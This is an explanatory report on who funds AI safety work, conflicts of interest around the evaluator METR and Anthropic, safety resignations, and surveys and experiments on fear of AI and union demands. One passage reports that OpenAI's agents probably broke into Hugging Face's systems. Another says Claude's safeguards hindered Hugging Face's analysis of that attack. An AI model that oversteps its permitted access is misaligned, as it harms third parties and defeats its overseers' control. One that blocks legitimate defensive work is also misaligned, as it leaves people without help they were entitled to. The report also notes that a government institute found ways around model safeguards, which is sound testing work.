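The biggest private donor is probably Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, give mostly through a foundation called Good Ventures, on the advice of Coefficient Giving, which called itself Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, put Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety research at $336 million, a figure that dates from 2023. Single grants can now be very large. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in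 October 2026 alone. (Epoch's estimates of the gap between open-weight and closed models therefore come from an institute that Moskovitz's money supports.)

Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype, donates on the recommendations of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Britain's AI Security Institute also funds research, some of it jointly with companies and philanthropies. The AI companies employ their own safety researchers and give some outside researchers free access to their models.

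Some of the donors' money goes to journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which places reporters at news outlets, received between $100,000 and $1 million each from Tallinn's fund and the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. Tarbell also publishes Transformer, whose *Editorial standards and ethics* discloses funding from Coefficient Giving and bars reporters from directly covering a company if, for example, their spouse works there.

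Open Philanthropy also set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for fellowships that place AI specialists in Washington. Müller and Spielkamp point out that a fellow it funded worked for Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. Heinrich had co-founded the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, so his interest in AI didn't come from the fellow. But a fellow may influence which dangers a senator hears about, and Open Philanthropy cared most about catastrophic ones.

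These sums are small by the industry's standards. Townhall says OpenAI is on track to lose about $14 billion in 2026, or roughly $336 million every nine days. But political influence costs far less than computing power, so a small budget can still matter.

The main donors have a stake in Anthropic. Tallinn led its first funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, also invested. In early 2025 Moskovitz and Tuna moved Anthropic shares into a nonprofit vehicle, according to a Forbes report cited in Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*. Moskovitz says he gets "no personal benefit" from the shares. Even so, the nonprofit will have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

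Owning the shares would not obviously make a donor more alarmist, because an investor in Anthropic should prefer rules the company can operate under to a ban on what it sells. Some campaigners who want to halt AI development complain that Open Philanthropy has been reluctant to fund anyone trying to stop the companies, and they too mention Moskovitz's shares. If they are right, the investment has made the safety movement milder. Tallinn signed the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause, which would also have applied to Anthropic.

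The ties will probably get closer. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and the November share sale made that wealth easier to donate. If safety groups receive even a small part of it, many will depend on Anthropic's share price much more directly than they do now.

### The charge against METR

Amodei named METR, a nonprofit, as a suitable evaluator to work inside AI companies. Its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. David Sacks told the companies to "stop pretending METR is independent when it is intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". In an X post that drew millions of views, Substack writer Kevin Bass (2026) argued that METR cannot risk damaging Anthropic because the foundations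 behind METR hold a fortune in Anthropic shares.

These and similar claims spread quickly through opinion columns. Some of them are true.

| Claim | Who made it | What the records show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moskovitz led Anthropic's first funding round | Townhall | False. Anthropic's announcement named Tallinn as the leader and Moskovitz as a participant |
| Moskovitz has spent over $1 billion on AI safety advocacy | Townhall | Unproven. The 2023 figure was $336 million, and it was for research |
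| Good Ventures holds over $7 billion of Anthropic shares, most of its portfolio | Bass | Doubtful. The $7 billion is an upper estimate, and the foundation's latest available tax filing does not name Anthropic |
| METR is on Anthropic's payroll | Bass | METR says it has taken no money from AI companies, though it uses their models free |
| Open Philanthropy partly funds METR | The American Conservative | Possible. METR's published list of donors omits it, but the list is incomplete |
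| METR is intertwined with Anthropic's investors | Sacks | True. METR's donors include Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn's fund |

The $7 billion comes from Forbes, which estimated that the donated shares were at most 0.8% of Anthropic. At the May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, a 0.8% stake would be worth $7.7 billion. Protos reports that Good Ventures' latest filing shows $10.1 billion in assets. Even if Good Ventures holds all the shares and the filing left them out, they would make up about 43% of the combined total. That is less than the majority Bass claims, but it would still make the foundation's budget depend heavily on one company.

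In 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million in grants to METR's parent organisation, the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. The centre's founder, Paul Christiano, once shared a house with Amodei and Open Philanthropy's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, according to *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Christiano and Amodei were advising Open Philanthropy at the time. Karnofsky later married Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, and now works at Anthropic. METR's 2024 page *Holden Karnofsky* listed him as an unpaid adviser and disclosed the marriage. METR's Ajeya Cotra used to make AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy.

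So Sacks is right that these people are close. They have shared employers, donors and in some cases a home, which probably affects how they judge one another. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* adds that METR shares a Berkeley building with other safety groups.

METR has tightened its rules on donations. In an earlier appeal for funds, Barnes wrote that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and would accept gifts from individual employees of AI companies, though not from senior decision-makers, as long as the gifts made up less than half its funding. METR now refuses any gift made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction, and promises to disclose conflicts of interest that it cannot remove. It still relies on the companies for free use of their models, and a company that disliked a finding could start charging for it.

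METR's published work is a better test of its independence than its connections are. In August 2026 Anthropic said that AI had not yet sped up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. It has promised to take serious precautions by the time that happens, including making its models harder to steal. METR spent 11 weeks checking the claim. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR found Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. On a rough calculation, AI alone would then have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, just short of Anthropic's threshold of 2. But METR's estimate of the total speedup has a range of 1.3 to 3, so Anthropic may already have passed the threshold.

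That is uncomfortable for Anthropic, but Bass could reply that it is also excellent publicity. A company that sells powerful AI may welcome an outsider calling its AI frighteningly powerful, and The Indian Express says that AI companies compete for the best score on METR's best-known chart. Criticism of Anthropic's methods is harder to explain as publicity. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that Anthropic had based a judgement of low risk mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

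METR's independence matters because outsiders can only partly check its reasoning and have to trust its judgement on the rest. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that Anthropic removed most of the argument for the 80% figure from the public version, including most of the evidence METR found most convincing. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that called the findings frightening, has received large grants from Open Philanthropy.

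### What independence would take

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR as an organisation meets most of this standard, apart from the free tokens. Accenture, a consulting firm that also evaluates Anthropic, seems to fall further short. The American Conservative says Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years, which would average $200 million a year.

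This would be only about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue, so the firm could survive losing it. Arthur Andersen could also have survived losing Enron, which paid it $52 million in 2000, less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. Yet Andersen approved accounts that hid enormous debts. The partners who handled Enron depended on it far more than the firm did.

An evaluator also needs access and the right to publish. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says six METR employees now have Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal systems, though not to customer data or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can demand narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing what they cover. SecureBio, which examines biological risks, has weaker terms and needs Anthropic's approval to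 publish. Reuters also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could say before these agreements.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November, including METR and Apollo Research. Apollo can publish what OpenAI's employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but said they fall short of Sam Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

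Some weeks earlier, OpenAI had dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even an evaluator with good computer access learns much less when staff are afraid to talk to it.

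Some of METR's harshest critics fear AI more than METR does. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, by a campaigner at the pressure group ControlAI, argues that evaluators claim to be independent of AI companies but are not. It adds that testing shifts the burden of proof to outsiders, who have to show that a model is dangerous, when the company should have to show that it is safe.

At present the companies choose who inspects them, which would be a problem even if METR had no personal ties to Anthropic. A public body could instead choose the evaluators, pay them from a levy on the companies, and guarantee their access by law. This would go some way to satisfy both Sacks and this campaigner. A levy of 0.1% on Anthropic's share sale would have raised $81 million, more than the $71 million that METR's donors pledged in the six months before Bass's post, so cost is not the obstacle. But the reform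 would need a law, and Sacks does not want one.

### People who had something to lose

Until May 2024, according to Vox, departing OpenAI employees could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause on shares, though Vox found his signature on company documents that gave OpenAI similar powers. OpenAI then dropped the threat to take back shares and released most former employees from the agreement.

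Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign when he left that spring. He estimated that the shares he risked losing were worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. OpenAI eventually let him keep them, but he could not have known that when he refused. He now runs a safety group that relies on donations, so his current warnings help his career in a way that his refusal did not.

The agreements also distorted the evidence that outsiders had. Before May 2024, former employees stood to lose a great deal of money by criticising OpenAI, so the small number who did is weak evidence that few were worried.

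Jacob Coxon gave up less than Kokotajlo, or at least less that he was certain to receive. He was 27 and had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic no more than four months before he left. NDTV reported that he left before his shares vested and ten weeks before Anthropic's listing. He wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He also said that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

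Erick Erickson's Townhall column treats the resignation as part of a campaign. The Wall Street Journal published its exclusive 18 minutes before Coxon's post. The first three accounts to spread the post belonged to people who run groups that have received money from Tallinn's fund. Coxon accepted a scholarship from Good Ventures in 2022. A researcher who sampled 3,500 accounts that reposted him found that 76% were foreign.

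The newspaper story shows planning, but someone who gives up a job to warn the public has good reason to speak to a newspaper first. Safety campaigners were, unsurprisingly, the first to notice a safety resignation, and Tallinn's fund supports many of them. Most of X's users live outside the United States, so one would expect a large foreign share for a post with 165 million views. The scholarship is the most informative item because it shows that Coxon had links with the safety movement long before he joined Anthropic. That makes him a weaker example of an insider who changed his mind after seeing what was going on, but it doesn't show that anyone paid him to resign.

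Even if someone had arranged the whole thing, that would reveal a motive and a way of getting the message out, but not whether AI systems are dangerous. Coxon's claim about what his colleagues believed is easier to check, and one of them, Evan Hubinger, backed him up. Hubinger, who worked at Anthropic and did not resign with Coxon, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. If he owns Anthropic shares, as its staff generally do, he had a financial reason not to say this just before investors could buy the stock. He also had a financial reason to stay, which fits Richard Seymour's description of people who fear the machine and go on building it.

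Four months is a short time, and Coxon's post contained few facts that an outsider could check. According to Prospect, Emily Bender objected to how journalists decided who counted as an expert, treating industry insiders with awe and putting critics in a "sceptics box". A researcher may well know what a model did in a recent test without being an authority on whether humanity will survive the decade.

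### Witnesses outside the companies

If money explained the fear of AI, people with no money in the industry should mostly be calm. This is hard to test because prominent people with no connection to the industry are hard to find. Geoffrey Hinton, who no longer works for Google, told the BBC in September 2026 that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", but he was also an early investor in Cohere, which sells language models.

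Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal professor who shared computing's Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, began warning about catastrophic risk from AI in 2023. He had spent decades helping to make AI work, which gave him an obvious reason to believe that he had done good. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit, to develop safer kinds of AI, with about $30 million from donors that included Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn. A critic can now link Bengio to Anthropic's early investors too, but he had reached his view two years before the donations.

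Britain's AI Security Institute has different incentives. Taxpayers fund it, and it belongs to a government that wants AI companies to invest in Britain, so reassuring findings would suit its employers better. In December 2025 it reported that it had found ways around the safeguards of every model it had tested, but also that some safeguards were getting much harder to defeat. Reporting that improvement makes it seem less likely that the institute exists to spread alarm. The institute isn't completely separate from the American safety groups. It has hired people from AI companies, and METR lists it as a donor.

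Incidents can provide evidence that does not depend on anyone's opinion. Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that somebody had broken into its systems, four days before OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI therefore did not choose when the break-in became public.

Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, earns its money from open-weight models. The American Conservative says that Hugging Face had to use one to analyse the attack because Claude's safeguards hindered the work. A reader might allow for the company's commercial interest when judging what the story implies about open models. The evidence for the break-in doesn't depend on Hugging Face's word, because OpenAI admitted the attack despite having strong commercial reasons to deny it.

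Failures that stay inside a company's own systems are easier to hide, and nobody outside can say how many go unreported.

### Investors who say the danger is exaggerated

Sacks has financial interests too. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* notes that he made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies, and that he still held a White House job when he accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. In November 2025 the New York Times counted, among his investments, 449 holdings in companies with ties to AI. Sacks disputed the account and said his government work had cost him money.

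If a 2022 scholarship discredits Coxon, Sacks's 449 holdings deserve at least as much scrutiny. They give him a motive to oppose rules that would lower the value of AI companies, and his government post gave him far more direct influence over policy than any of Open Philanthropy's fellows had. Marc Andreessen's firm has a similar motive for backing the election fund Leading the Future.

METR's own list of supporters confirms Sacks's point about its donors, so his investments do not affect whether it is true.

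## Surveys and experiments on who fears AI and what the warnings do

Shareholdings and resignations are evidence about a few dozen people, but surveys can show whether fear of AI is related to financial interest among researchers in general. Experiments can show how warnings affect the people who read them. Critics of AI safety expect insiders to believe what suits their employers, and the public to pay less attention to deepfakes, surveillance and lost jobs after hearing about extinction.

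### The comparison with tobacco

Kayser-Bril (2026), in the AlgorithmWatch article *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI companies have found a new tactic. When the heads of several American cigarette companies met in New York in December 1953 to discuss the growing evidence against smoking, they decided to call for more research instead of attacking the findings directly, and other industries later copied them. Tobacco companies were sowing doubt about a present harm, whereas AI executives talk about an enormous future one. Kayser-Bril says this talk makes discrimination and false information look minor and suggests that only the people who build the machines can control them. He points out that even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe.

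Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. American government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 discussed the risks of AI without mentioning the collapse of society. In March 2023 Elon Musk and some other executives signed the open letter calling for a pause, but none of them paused. That September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated a statement about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed. Seconds later she praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed, and within months, he writes, she was pushing to weaken much of the AI Act.

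A simpler explanation for much of this is the release of ChatGPT between the 2021 documents and the 2023 speech. Officials may have begun to discuss more powerful AI because they had just seen it. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign the March 2023 letter, which asked them to stop training larger models. If the companies hoped that talk of extinction would save them from the AI Act, it didn't work at the time. The version the EU adopted in 2024 kept its rules on present harms and added duties for general-purpose models.

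Sarah Shoker's version of the argument does not require a deliberate plan. She told the Associated Press, in the report carried by the Los Angeles Times, that Silicon Valley is more comfortable discussing future threats than data centres, mass surveillance or the use of AI in war.

Whether concern about one subject displaces concern about another probably depends on whose attention is at stake. A person can worry about both, but a newspaper has limited space on its front page, a parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings, and a foundation cannot spend the same dollar on two dangers.

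### What extinction headlines did to readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on members of the public. Between February and June 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part in more than one. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

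Participants in the main groups read five headlines, each with a few lines of text. One group read about existential risks, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The headlines came from real stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ only in what they read about. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

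If extinction stories distract people, those who read them should have rated present harms lower than the control group did.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Significant after correction? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
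| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Narrowly not (P = 0.051) |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many, three or four would pass the usual significance test by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

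The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, though an additional ten-point scale in Study 3 showed no significant effect after correction. In the first study, they also made people think AI was more capable of causing present harms, which is the opposite of distracting from them. Only the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2 supports the critics, and the larger Study 3 did not reproduce it. Half the participants in Study 2 were British and everyone in Study 3 was American, so the headlines may have affected British readers differently. Participants thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

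This is good evidence that a few alarming stories do not make people stop caring about bias or misinformation. But ratings do not force people to choose between harms, since anyone can give two of them nine out of ten. The first two studies also asked participants to rank outcomes, which does force a choice, but the published article concentrates on the ratings. Participants also read five headlines in one sitting, which is very different from living through the weeks of coverage that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation.

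### Newsrooms, legislatures and foundations

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise chatbots, accepts that the experiments are evidence against the idea that the warnings simply distract individuals, but says they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and institutional agendas. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure harms that researchers have already documented.

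*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out what critics would have to prove about each supposed effect of talk about extinction, such as more hype or more prominence for technology executives. They would have to show that the effect exists, that the talk caused it, and that it draws attention from present harms. The paper finds most of these links doubtful, but grants that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could well distract people.

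Most of the evidence about the press is anecdotal. In June 2023 Nature published an editorial telling people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. According to *Big bang, low bar*, which criticises the editorial, the Washington Post ran an equally dismissive article a week later about students at elite universities who feared an AI apocalypse. Two prominent publications were therefore objecting to the attention paid to extinction within months of the first open letter, but that doesn't prove that present harms got as much space as before. Researchers could test this by counting stories about deepfakes or biased software before and after a burst of extinction headlines, such as the one in September 2026.

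Official documents seem to contain both kinds of concern. *WHO and artificial intelligence* draws on work by Bory and colleagues, who distinguish "strong" narratives about superintelligence or existential risk from "weak" narratives about specific applications. They found marked ambivalence between the two in policy debates and documents.

Some legislators have explicitly refused to be distracted. A House of Lords committee concluded that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not divert policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks, child abuse material and disinformation, as *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts. The committee thought a catastrophe less likely but did not rule one out. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, on catastrophic risks, in September 2025, and two weeks later he signed a law on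 companion chatbots, prompted largely by harm to teenagers. The Californian example shows that a legislature can deal with both subjects in the same session, but neither example shows what legislators would have done without warnings of extinction.

The argument that extinction warnings distract from present harms is stronger for donors, because of how some of them choose causes. In their position paper for AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp explain that if a donor multiplies even a 1% chance of extinction by the number of people who might ever live, the result outweighs any harm to people alive today. They add that this suits the companies because the risk of extinction never threatens the next quarter's profits, which are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't.

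Spending on AI safety takes money from work on present harms only if the donor would otherwise have funded that work. Dustin Moskovitz's foundation also gives heavily to global health, so the money it gave to AI safety might otherwise have bought malaria nets. Other donors funded work on present harms while the risk of human extinction from AI was in the news. In November 2023, during the British government's summit on the dangers of advanced AI, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that ten foundations had committed more than $200 million to projects on AI in the public interest, including workers' rights and democracy.

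### Fear and the pay cheque

Under the rationalisation claim, an AI company's staff should be more afraid of AI than academics are if fear suits the company, and less afraid if reassurance suits it, as it suited cigarette makers. Richard Seymour's argument predicts that staff will believe both that AI could kill everyone and that their own employer should keep building it.

AI Impacts, a research group with ties to the AI safety movement, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Its 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had 2,778 respondents, who had all published at leading conferences or in a leading journal. On one question, the median respondent gave a 5% probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures.

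AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that researchers in industry and in universities both gave medians of at least 5%. This counts against the idea that only people with a stake in AI companies take the danger seriously. Money could still have a smaller effect, because two groups can have the same median while one contains many more people who are very worried. "Industry" also covers far more than the companies that issue the warnings. It includes, for example, researchers who improve a retailer's recommendations and have little to gain from a rise in Anthropic's share price.

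AI Impacts published its most recent survey, conducted in December 2024, only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results, the median answer had doubled to 10% and the mean had risen to 18.3%. Models had improved in the meantime and AI companies had become more valuable, so the rise could reflect new evidence or financial interest. AI Impacts thinks the survey under-represents researchers at frontier companies, who now publish less in the venues it samples.

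The same researchers worried more about present harms. For 83% of them, false information such as deepfakes was a substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said the same of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. They also disagreed about how fast AI should develop over the next five years, with 34% wanting faster development and 34% wanting slower. High estimates of the danger therefore did not lead the profession to agree on either a pause or a race.

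Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the 2023 survey. Frightened people may be keener to answer, and self-selection can make a large difference. People who attended a public event on the subject at Harvard, for example, gave a median of about 50%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). But AI Impacts wrote individually to every researcher it could reach, did not mention risk in the invitation, and paid people to reply. In 2023, respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. They had not built careers on fear of AI, so rationalisation is a poor explanation of their answers, though some may have just picked a small round number.

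Survey answers also depend heavily on how the question is asked. According to Portfolio, when another survey asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to name their main concern in their own words, only 3% named existential risk. Someone can give a disaster a 5% chance and still worry more about other things.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. He asked them to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) and divided the respondents by job.

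| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

On the first three statements, industry staff were a little less worried than academics, as the cigarette model predicts. But the averages imply that these figures come from only about 14 people in industry and 7 safety researchers. With groups that small, a gap of 0.3 between academics and industry could easily be due to chance.

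The big gap is between safety researchers and everyone else. A critic can say that safety researchers need the danger to be real because their jobs depend on it, but they could equally have chosen the job because they were already worried, or become worried by studying the subject. Field favours the last explanation. Only 21% of his respondents knew much about "instrumental convergence", the idea that machines with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and avoid being switched off. Those who knew about it were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and people who fear AI have more reason to read about it. Most of the safety researchers in the survey came from a Cambridge fellowship programme that paid for it.

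A larger group of experts, mostly outside the frontier companies, also expects serious trouble. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 specialists in three rounds, letting them revise their answers after seeing one another's reasons. Of those who gave an employer, only nine, about 4%, worked for a frontier AI company. The experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The definition of catastrophe was broad and included losses of more than $100 billion. The experts' second-highest concern, just behind weapons and cyberattacks, was the concentration of power, a fear that AI companies have little reason to promote.

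None of these surveys can properly test Seymour's argument. Researchers would need to ask the same people, before and after they joined a frontier company, how dangerous AI is, who should build it and how many shares they own. If new employees kept their fears but became much more confident that their employer was careful as their shares rose in value, that would strongly support his argument.

### The commercial value of a warning

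A warning works as advertising only if it makes AI look powerful and then persuades someone to buy or invest. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments give some support to the first step, since extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of doing harm. There is much less evidence that warnings lead people to buy or invest.

Fear does not seem to keep many people away from chatbots. In October 2025, YouGov polled 1,770 American adults about AI for Yahoo News. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% that it would become too advanced for humans to control. Yet 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. People may use a product because it looks powerful, or because it summarises documents well, whatever anyone says about extinction. Telling these explanations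 apart would require showing a warning to one group of potential customers and not to another, then offering both the same subscription.

If AI companies' warnings are meant as advertising to the general public, they have not been very effective. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2025, only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 56% of AI experts. A Gallup poll that year found that 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites a survey by the AI Policy Institute in which 83% favoured regulating or slowing AI, though the institute campaigns for regulation, so its wording deserves scrutiny. These figures don't show that warnings caused the pessimism, but a company that wanted customers without regulation would not want such results.

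It is also unclear how much the warnings of September 2026 changed public opinion. Eight days after Coxon resigned, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a poll in which about two-thirds saw a moderate risk. Calling something a moderate risk is different from calling it likely, so this result does not show an increase on YouGov's 53%.

Investors are a smaller audience and may respond differently. The PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes told the Associated Press that big AI companies could present themselves as the safest bet, both to investors and to suppliers of computing power such as Nvidia and Google, and so deprive smaller rivals of money and chips. This would entrench large companies without any law, but it is one analyst's opinion, and nobody has measured the effect. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* suggests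 that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the fear, in which case the two would rise together even if neither affected the other. Anthropic listed only in November, so its share price can't yet settle the question.

Polls suggest that Americans worry about losing jobs at least as much as about losing control of AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in August 2025, 71% feared that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, while 63% in YouGov's poll thought it would escape human control. The questions differ, so the eight-point gap means little. A British experiment compared the two fears directly. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, had 3,467 adults read about various harms from AI and then measured how willing they were to act. Environmental damage motivated them most. On an index that set it at 100, job losses scored 58 and human extinction 14.

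This result gives Shoker's argument some unexpected support. If extinction is the danger that least moves people to act, a company facing protests over its data centres has good reason to prefer talking about extinction, even if hearing about it does not make anyone care less about other dangers. But the experiment tested ordinary citizens, and politicians may react differently. The Associated Press reported that Democratic governors were rushing to show that they took the warnings of September 2026 seriously.

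## What unions want from AI rules and what they have won

Few people would say that concern about injuries at work served factory owners. American unions won a national law on workplace safety in 1970, against the wishes of many employers. Business groups strongly opposed the Democrats' bill when Congress first considered such a law in 1968. The next year, President Nixon's administration offered a weaker version that gave the Labor Department less power and the states more, as business representatives had suggested. MacLaury, in *The Job Safety Law of 1970*, describes a three-year struggle that ended when Nixon signed the Occupational Safety and Health Act on 29 December 1970. The Act let the federal government set and enforce standards for most of the country's workers. By then businesses supported it too, according to *Forty Years Later, The Fight for Safety in the Workplace Goes On* (2010),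 an article by the postal workers' union APWU, and Congress had created a separate commission to hear employers' appeals.

Unions worry mostly about how employers use AI, and much less about what AI might do on its own. They want a person to decide who is hired, who is fired and what workers are paid. They also want limits on surveillance, notice when software monitors or evaluates workers, and consent before a company copies someone's face, voice or writing. Some want minimum staffing levels, such as a driver in every truck, and nearly all want a say before an employer introduces an AI system.

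Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, told the story of a worker's death in a speech in April 2026. She said the worker reported feeling ill, an AI system replied that the worker should carry on or risk dismissal, and the worker died. Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026) names neither the worker nor the employer, so the story is hard to check. But this could happen without advanced AI if an employer had replaced a supervisor with simple software.

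### The AFL-CIO's programme and its poll

The AFL-CIO has 65 member unions with nearly 15 million workers. It set out its "workers first" programme in AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which has eight priorities:

1. Stronger rights to organise and to bargain over new technology
2. Limits on harmful uses of AI at work, with human review of automated decisions and a right to appeal
3. Consent and payment before anyone trains AI on creative work
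4. Training run jointly by unions and employers
5. A place for workers in publicly funded AI research
6. Explanations of automated decisions, and liability for systems that do harm
7. Government purchasing that favours safe systems and involves public-sector unions early
8. Protection from discrimination, and from deepfakes that mislead voters

The programme calls for some measures that people worried about catastrophe also want, including testing before and during use, protection for whistleblowers, and heavy financial penalties for companies whose systems hurt the public, though it does not mention extinction or machines that escape human control. It also says that workers must be free to override an AI system in a life-or-death situation without being punished, so a nurse who thinks the system is wrong about a patient's condition could act on her own judgement.

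Shuler cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could displace about 7% of American workers within ten years. The programme includes advance notice, income support and retraining, but not a ban on replacing people. Some of the proposals would help unions as organisations as well as their members, since bargaining rights bring in members and joint training brings work to the unions' own training centres. That is a reason to examine the proposals carefully, as it is when Anthropic proposes a law that would suit its own interests.

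The AFL-CIO's 2026 poll needs the same care, because the federation ran it with David Binder Research to test support for its own programme. Shuler said it had surveyed more than 1,200 workers. Of these, 95% wanted a human to make decisions on hiring, firing and pay, and 94% wanted to know if AI was monitoring them. According to the AFL-CIO's *New Polling*, only 7% of those currently working said their employer had disclosed how or when it used AI to monitor them, while 70% said it had not.

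The federation calls the difference between the 94% and the 7% a "10-to-1 gap", but that ratio is more than 13 to 1. The 10-to-1 ratio is between the 70% of workers who had not been told and the 7% who had. Some of the 70% may have had no AI monitoring them, in which case their employers had nothing to disclose.

Accounts of the sample also differ. Digital Watch's *Workers demand human oversight as AI reshapes workplaces in USA* gives 1,588 respondents. People's World's *Voters trust unions over corporations to deal with AI* gives 1,164 registered voters, with 364 extra union members included so their answers could be analysed separately. The federation drew on several surveys, which may explain the difference.

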